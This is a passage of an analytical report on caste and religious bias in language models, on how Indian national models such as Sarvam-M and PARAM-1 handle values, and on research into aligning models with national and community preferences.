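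The researchers then told Llama 4 and BharatGPT to ignore caste labels and refuse biased viewpoints. Llama's gap between same-caste and other matches fell from 1.61 to 1.08 points for men judging women, and from 1.41 to 0.93 for women judging men. BharatGPT's gap fell from 0.53 to 0.16 for women but stayed at about 0.4 for men. The rest of the prompt still asked for the view of someone with a stated caste and a traditional family, so the instructions contradicted each other. A higher social acceptance score after such an instruction may also be less accurate.

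### Whose weddings, and whose crimes

Caste also affects what models write when nobody asks them to judge a match. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters with census figures. In half the prompts, they asked the model to mention caste where relevant.

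The "General" castes, the official term for people outside the groups that qualify for reserved places in education and public jobs, appeared far too often. In birth stories, they exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were over-represented in every state and for every ritual.

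The researchers also tried showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "another" or "a different" one. In Rajasthan and Odisha, the General-caste excess often disappeared or reversed, but birth stories from Uttar Pradesh still had an excess of 43 points with one of these prompts. The requests barely changed the mix of religions in three of the states. In Odisha, they produced more stories about tribal rituals but hardly any more about Muslims, who make up 14 per cent of Indians. Many of the ritual stories called the characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, and the model invented caste names more often for Odisha than for any other state.

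Seth and colleagues think the model turns a small advantage in its training text into near-total dominance in its answers. That would fit the formula from the first section, under which a view with 70 per cent support appeared in almost every answer. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because outsiders don't know how often each community appears in GPT-4 Turbo's training text.

The wedding stories also contained far more inter-caste marriages than India does, at roughly the rate expected if each partner's caste were picked at random. GPT-4 Turbo's stories therefore made Uttar Pradesh seem both more upper-caste and more tolerant than it is. A publisher who wants a fairer set of stories for schools could name the community in each prompt, which works better than asking for variety.

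*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers stereotypes about 85 identities: 24 castes, 12 religious groups, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. People from different regions and communities listed stereotypes they had encountered, and five sociologists checked the lists. GPT-4o helped turn these and other topics into 20,000 scenarios, which annotators reviewed. In some, a model had to choose the more plausible of two stories that differed only in a character's identity, such as a Hindu or a Muslim man picking a tourist's pocket. In others, it had to guess who was responsible for something, or write advice or a report.

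None of the 14 models was Indian-built. In one set of crime scenarios, the models chose the Dalit nearly 70 per cent of the time and the Brahmin less than 35 per cent. People from Bihar, Jharkhand and the north-east also fared badly, as did tribes when the researchers compared them with large regional groups. Followers of larger religions tended to fare worse than Buddhists, Jains and Sufis, so the models didn't simply favour the majority.

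On average, the models linked a group with its stereotype in more than half of cases. Nawale and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 33 per cent, which counts refusal as one of three equally likely outcomes. A model that never refused and chose randomly between two identities would reach 50 per cent, so the average alone is not very informative. The differences between groups are stronger evidence. The rate was about 72 per cent for Dalits, whom models often linked with low-status work, and about 40 per cent for Brahmins.

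GPT-4 Turbo and the models in *FairI Tales* are now old, so these exact rates probably don't apply to current models. But one of the remedies is easy to try on any model. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the choices, the models declined to pick a culprit more often.

### What Sarvam and BharatGen say about values

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a government-funded group of universities, are two developers central to India's plans for national models. According to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026), Sarvam trained its 2026 models with support from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme worth about 104 billion rupees.

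Both say much more about languages than about values. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* explains how the company adapted Mistral Small, a French model, using examples in English and ten Indian languages. Urdu was not one of them. Sarvam also gave the model "character training", in two parts:

- A Llama model looked for answers biased towards political entities, ideologies, regions, cultural groups, nationalities or races. It flagged about 0.5 per cent, and Sarvam replaced them. The list doesn't name caste or religion, and the published example is an answer about American elections that repeated the Chinese government's position.
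- About 5 per cent of answers needed more Indian context, such as local customs or schooling, so Sarvam had them rewritten.

Sarvam AI wanted its model, Sarvam-M, to have a character that emphasises Indian cultural values, but doesn't say which ones. AIKosh, the government's collection of AI models, repeats the claim that Sarvam-M "authentically reflects and emphasizes Indian cultural values". Those values can conflict, since they include both marrying within one's caste and the long campaign against caste.

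For its 2026 models, Sarvam AI built safety examples around risks specific to India and followed an internal specification modelled on other companies' published charters. Because the specification is internal, Indians can't look up how it treats discrimination, as Swiss readers can with the Apertus charter.

BharatGen's founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, that India must control "the values embedded in post-training", along with the data and the training process. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what BharatGen did about values. For this Hindi and English model, BharatGen removed training examples that were offensive, casteist, or "politically or religiously sensitive in the Indian context".

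Removing casteist insults from training data is easy to defend, but removing politically or religiously sensitive text could also remove questions about reserved university places or a Muslim widow's inheritance. A model trained without such questions gets less practice at answering them. The team also added question-and-answer pairs from DharmaWiki, which explains the culture, philosophy and history of *Sanatana Dharma*, a name for Hindu tradition. They describe no equivalent source for Islam or Christianity. The other in-house sources they describe are literature, speeches, everyday conversation and texts on subjects such as law and farming. PARAM-1 probably learned to explain Hindu ideas better than those of other traditions.

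### Knowing about India

Developers' published tests mostly measure knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the tests BharatGen reported for PARAM-1 and its successor, which cover culture, comprehension and reasoning. Pundalik and colleagues also checked PARAM-1 for toxic statements about 13 minority groups, but the test they used was designed in the United States and doesn't cover caste. Neither developer appears to have published results on questions that divide Indian communities.

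*BharatBBQ* (2025) independently tested Sarvam's models for stereotypes. It adapts an American test that asks questions a short text doesn't settle, such as which of two people failed an exam, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Sarvam-1, an early model, had bias scores between 0.29 and 0.46 across eight languages (higher scores mean more stereotyped answers). Sarvam-M's scores were between 0.16 and 0.27. Sarvam-M is a much larger model built on a different base, so its character training may explain little of the improvement. The scores also combine caste and religion with other categories such as age.

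India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its own set of tests in July 2026. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) compares Sarvam-M with four foreign models that anyone can download:

| Model | Cultural knowledge | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 20% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20% | 40% |
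| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 10% | 60% |

Sarvam-M's apparently large lead in cultural knowledge comes from tests with only five questions per model. By the ministry's own calculation, even the gap between Sarvam-M and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). The scores on the combined "India Fairness Index" are also uncertain, because the abstract lists 80 per cent for both Sarvam-M and Gemma, while the results list 76.6 for Sarvam-M and 83.1 for Gemma.

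The "cultural" questions are about the constitution, history, health, farming and state government. A model could answer all of them correctly and still rate a Dalit bridegroom 4 out of 10. The test closest to communal conflict includes requests for material that incites violence between religions or castes, among other harmful requests. All five models refused every prompt they received, but refusing to incite violence is much easier than advising a couple, and again each model received only five prompts.

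A larger study suggests that models can know facts about Indian communities and still misrepresent them in stories. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) describes work by Bhagat and colleagues in which 108 annotators from 71 regions checked stories that models had written about these communities. The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories, although models correctly answered about 77 per cent of factual questions on the same material in English.

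### Describing the norm, applying it or refusing it

Suppose a Dalit man asks how a Brahmin woman's parents are likely to react to him. The model should describe the caste norm truthfully, say that families vary a great deal, and explain where the couple can get protection if relatives threaten them. Refusing to discuss caste would leave him unprepared, and the model could describe the parents' likely reaction without endorsing it.

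A matrimonial site uses the same model to score 5,000 candidates for a Brahmin client. If the scores follow caste, the model is applying the norm to people who never agreed to be judged by it. Naik and colleagues argue that a system should treat caste as a protected attribute and never use it to rank or exclude people. They suggest changing only the caste on a profile and checking that the score stays the same. Surnames and home towns often reveal caste, so removing the label wouldn't be enough.

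The difficult requests lie between these two. A woman might ask for help writing an advertisement for a husband of her own caste. She is free to marry whom she likes, and a lecture from a state-sponsored model probably wouldn't change her mind. The model could reasonably help her state her preference but decline to rate other castes. Dalit men are excluded whether she states the preference or the model rates them. But when she states it herself, she knows caste is the reason, whereas a compatibility score of 4.57 looks like an expert's opinion of the man.

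India's constitution supports something close to this position. Article 15 forbids the state from discriminating by caste, religion or sex, and Article 17 bans untouchability by private people as well as the state. Neither article requires anyone to marry outside their caste. A government service that ranked Dalits lower because of their caste would clearly breach Article 15. It is less clear whether the article binds a private company that trains a model with public money.

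India's constitution guarantees equality but also allows reserved places for disadvantaged castes, so a model that refused every question about caste would fail the students those places are for. A model should give a Dalit and a Brahmin equally good answers and never treat caste as evidence of someone's character or ability. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of the constitution, offers a way to test the second requirement. It removes the identity from a sentence and records how often a model fills the gap with a caste or a religion. Its dataset covers 136 caste groups and six religions.

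On caste, liberal multiculturalists and civic integrationists would largely agree with this approach. Consociationalists would have more trouble with caste, because upper-caste leaders could end up writing the Hindu chapter of a charter. Okin's objection to group rights is similar: older men might speak for women.

The constitution gives less guidance on religious family law. It guarantees equality between the sexes, protects religious freedom and directs the state to work towards a common civil code, but it leaves the separate religious laws in place for now. A model therefore has to tell a Muslim daughter that she will normally inherit half her brother's share, and that many Indians, including many Muslims, think this violates the guarantee of equality. It can also tell her parents about a legal way to avoid the rule. In 2023 a Muslim couple in Kerala with three daughters remarried each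 other under the Special Marriage Act so that secular inheritance law would apply to their estate.

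## Do national models reflect their own populations?

Governments expect a national model to reflect the nation better than a foreign one would. Researchers have mostly tested this by checking what models know about a country, or by comparing models' answers with surveys of its people. In a plural society, a model also has to cope when two communities' values conflict, so it helps to keep three measures apart:

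- **Knowing a culture.** The model can explain that coastal custom gives a daughter half her brother's share, and why.
- **Matching survey answers.** The model supports the custom about as often as people in the country do.
- **Handling a conflict between two cultures.** A coastal man dies, and his widow, who comes from the majority, disagrees with his parents about the estate. The model gives advice that both sides could accept as fair.

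A model could explain the custom perfectly, match the views of the 70 per cent of citizens who reject it, and still be useless to the widow and her parents-in-law.

### Exam questions about the home country

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions in six languages. The 100 to 227 questions for each language came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty.

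| Language | Home-built or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon, 8 billion parameters | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama, 8 billion (Swedish) | 61.4% | 95.0% |
| French | Mistral, 123 billion | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen2, 72 billion | 85.3% | 81.7% |

Only the Chinese model, Qwen2, beat GPT-4o. The percentages imply a test of 109 questions, so Qwen2 led by four answers. A version of Qwen2 with a tenth of the parameters got the same score. The Chinese questions came from a public benchmark that Alibaba had already used to evaluate Qwen2, so familiarity with that kind of question may explain part of the lead.

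The Thai result looks worse than it is, because GPT-4o is almost certainly far larger than Typhoon. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3, the model Typhoon's developers started from. Llama got three more Thai questions right than Typhoon did, so the extra Thai training didn't improve exam results, but it did improve fluency. Native speakers who rated answers without knowing which model wrote them gave Typhoon 3.0 out of 5 for fluency in Thai and Llama 1.0, though they rated Llama higher for fit with Thai culture, at 3.5 to Typhoon's 3.0.

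Korean raters preferred GPT-4o's advice on everyday situations (4.8 to 4.3 for cultural fit) but preferred HyperClovaX's continuation of a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3). With only 15 raters for six languages, differences this small mean little.

These models date from around 2024, and later evidence is more favorable to local training. A small experiment with French-focused models in *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of natively sourced questions, suggests that regional text adds cultural knowledge that general fluency doesn't provide. India's government also found Sarvam-M ahead of foreign models on cultural knowledge, though it asked each model only five questions.

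The language of the question also affects how well a model recalls local knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and models adapted for Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish. The models were generally more proficient in English, but once proficiency was separated from knowledge, nearly all of them accessed local knowledge better in the local language. Users of foreign models therefore probably get this benefit too, which weakens the case for building a national model just to store local facts.

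*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) updates the comparison with ten models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, alongside local models from ten countries. But it uses only one language per country, which for India is Hindi, so a good Indian score would be no evidence of how well a model serves Tamil speakers.

### Training a model on a country's survey answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tried to teach models a country's values from survey data:

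1. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.
2. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, and dropped questions about facts and personal habits.
3. For each respondent and each group, a language model wrote five requests for advice. Each came with one reply that fitted the respondent's answers and one that didn't. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents, and the preferred reply advises against it.
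4. A further step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.
5. The researchers trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

The results were tested against GLOBE, a different survey, which covers about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored their answers on the same dimensions.

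Training reduced the average gap between a model and its country by 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the model where the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent. Real survey answers also worked better as training data than invented personas. With 5,000 training examples each, the Indian survey data reduced the gap by 18.1 per cent, while personas from PersonaHub, which the makers of Apertus used, reduced it by 7.0 per cent.

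However, the five trained models came out very similar. The countries differ from each other by an average of 0.494 points on the GLOBE scales, but the models differed by only 0.089. The training therefore preserved about 18 per cent of the difference between countries. The loss happened during the country-specific training, which used DPO. When the researchers instead trained models to imitate the preferred replies, this preserved 23 per cent of the difference after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. The differences were much clearer in the data, where a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the generated replies 78 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

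This makes the main result less impressive. The Indian model's gap fell from 1.304 points to 0.943, which is still nearly twice the typical difference between two countries. If another country's model differed from the Indian one by the typical 0.089 points, its gap from India's scores would be at most 1.032, 21 per cent smaller than the original Llama's. So about three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement probably came from a change that all five models shared, not from learning anything specifically Indian.

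Human evaluators also noticed an improvement. In 72 per cent of comparisons, Indians judged the India-trained model's reply more typical of their country than the original Llama's. The figure was 71 per cent for Japan and 58 per cent for Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The evaluators never compared the Indian model with the Japanese one, which would have been a better test of whether the Indian model had learned Indian values.

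### What a national average hides

Agarwal and colleagues use national averages as targets. Suppose a survey in the hypothetical country asks people to rate equal inheritance from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 6 among the majority, 2 on the coast, 4 in the hill community and 5 nationally. A model that scores 5 matches the target exactly, although no community's average is 5 and the coast's is three points away.

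The researchers matched their 100 respondents per country to the population by sex, age and education, but not by religion, language or ethnicity. A typical sample of 100 Indians would include about 14 Muslims, whose answers would go into the same model as everyone else's. The dataset keeps each person's answers separate, and the differences between people in the same country survived the conversion into training examples, but training one model per country merges the answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a national average is only one possible target, and a developer could use their method to train on one community's answers instead.

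The human evaluation has a similar limitation. Evaluators said which reply was more typical of their country and which was closer to their own values, but the published analysis uses only their judgments about the country. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society valued harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The evaluators were also unrepresentative. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

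Other measures reward agreement with the majority even more directly. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compares ten models with people from single-culture and mixed groups, using a "competence" score that rises as answers get closer to the group's majority pattern. It rightly warns that a higher score doesn't mean better cultural knowledge. A coastal woman who rejects her community's custom would score lower even if she understood it well.

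A model that matches its population's average views can also endorse discrimination. Where respondents said that men should have more right to a job than women, the *PLURAL* examples contain arguments for that position. On average, training barely changed the models' scores for gender equality, and the researchers suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change. If so, the coastal daughter benefits because the model doesn't match the average. A government that trains on survey answers has to decide in advance which popular views its model should not adopt.

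### Disagreement within countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people which chatbot replies they preferred, surveying 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four replies to each.

Most sets of replies varied along one of two scales that researchers often use to compare countries. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy. Each set had one reply from each end of the scale, one balanced reply and Llama's default reply.

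In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both scales. But the distributions looked much alike across countries, so the scales did not explain differences between them. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the requests were ordinary and non-political, whereas the surveys behind the scales ask about subjects like God and abortion. Countries might differ more on requests about inheritance than on requests about how to talk to one's mother.

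For a national model, this finding matters more than any ranking of countries by how well models fit them. A ranking compares a model's answers with each country's average. If people within a country disagree widely, a model can match the average and still give millions of citizens answers they dislike. Replacing a foreign model with a national one doesn't solve this problem, and the government would face it even if its country's average were identical to America's.

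Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. Each person saw only about seven requests for each scale, and the main analysis excludes requests where they chose Llama's default reply. If everyone had picked at random among the other three replies, about a quarter of people would have scored more than 0.2 from the midpoint of a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The survey also doesn't show whether people disagreed along communal lines. The researchers matched the samples by age, gender, education and region, but by race only in the United States.

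They also found that, in English, all 21 models they tested gave mostly secular and self-expressive replies, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, as is usual when developers collect preference data, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time. If none of the candidate answers supports the coastal custom, coastal raters can't choose one that does, however many of them are on the panel.

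As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on these more varied replies beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, whereas fine-tuning on ordinary replies could hardly steer models towards any of the four kinds of values.

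Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and half the annotators made 67 or more comparisons, so researchers can separate lasting preferences from noise better than they could with the survey. The dataset also has subsets balanced by ethnicity, which could help show whether members of the same community tend to agree.

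### Who rates, and how developers use the ratings

If people in a country disagree, a developer has to choose the raters and decide how to use their conflicting ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters for each reply. They then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o mini score the models' replies for toxicity and emotional awareness.

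| What the researchers varied | Outcome | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
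| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Models trained on ratings from women were less toxic than those trained on ratings from men. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White people scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black people. For toxicity, keeping every rating instead of only the majority's made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender, and the choice of algorithm made four times as much. For emotional awareness, the raters' politics and ethnicity mattered almost as much as the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. The researchers didn't train separate models on German and American ratings.

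Part of the advantage of keeping all ratings could come from having more data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies, so a model trained only on unanimous ratings had few examples to learn from. But averaging and majority voting both leave one score per reply, and their results differed. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping all ratings (0.242), while majority voting reduced it by 0.158. The minority's ratings apparently contained useful information that majority voting discarded.

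A national developer can therefore get a real benefit with little effort by using a finer scale and keeping dissenting ratings. It would still have to decide whose standard to judge success by. The standard here was GPT-4o mini's scores, which agreed with experts' 85 per cent of the time, but another community might score the same answers differently. Training on all the ratings also still produces a single model, which has to respond in some way even when coastal and majority raters disagree about whether an answer insults the custom.

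### Does another language bring other values?

A multilingual model might already serve each community if its values changed with the language of the request. Coastal people would write in their own language and get answers that reflected coastal values. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested whether models' political opinions differ between languages, using 239 political statements from European voting-advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they analysed the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed.

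The models' overall left-right position didn't differ significantly between English and the other languages. Their positions did differ on a few issues. For example, they supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

The researchers then trained two models to be more left-wing or right-wing, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This suggests that each model has one set of opinions across all five languages, rather than separate sets that happen to agree.

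A developer who aligned a model in the majority's language would therefore probably change its values in the coastal language too. A civic integrationist would welcome this, because giving everyone the same answer would be easier. A consociationalist who wanted the coastal version to follow coastal norms would need to train it to do so.

All five languages in this study are Western, and values may vary more elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi, and in the earlier human rights tests, most models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi. However, in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found that most value scores of two American and two Chinese models didn't change significantly between English and Chinese.

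Even when a model's values change with the language, they may not match those of the language's speakers. Brahmins, Dalits and Muslims all speak Hindi, so a more traditional answer in Hindi would suit some of them much better than others. Greater fluency doesn't guarantee a better match either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that as OpenAI's models improved at Dutch, their answers moved further from Dutch survey results. Google's Gemma models did get closer to survey results as their language skills improved.

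### When two cultures meet in one request

Researchers have often tested what models know about cultures and how well the models' answers match surveys, but they have rarely tested how models handle a conflict between two cultures. Neither the Swiss survey nor *Hidden Consensus* tested this.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on groups smaller than countries. It gave 17 models descriptions of online communities and asked which of about four replies each community would prefer. The best model was right 40 per cent of the time. Predicting how opinion divided within a community was harder than predicting its favourite reply, and accuracy was lower for small communities. But the communities were Reddit forums, which people join because they share an interest, and the test considered them one at a time, so no model had to advise people from two communities who disagreed.

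A more direct test could use the dispute over the estate. Researchers would send the model the same facts twice, once from the widow and once from her parents-in-law. The family can divide the estate only once, so the model would fail if it told each side to insist on its own community's rule, even if both answers were accurate and popular with the people who received them.

Readers from both communities would then judge whether each of the two answers described their side's position correctly, and whether they could accept its advice if they were on the losing side. The readers should include coastal women who reject the custom, and the researchers should report each community's results separately.
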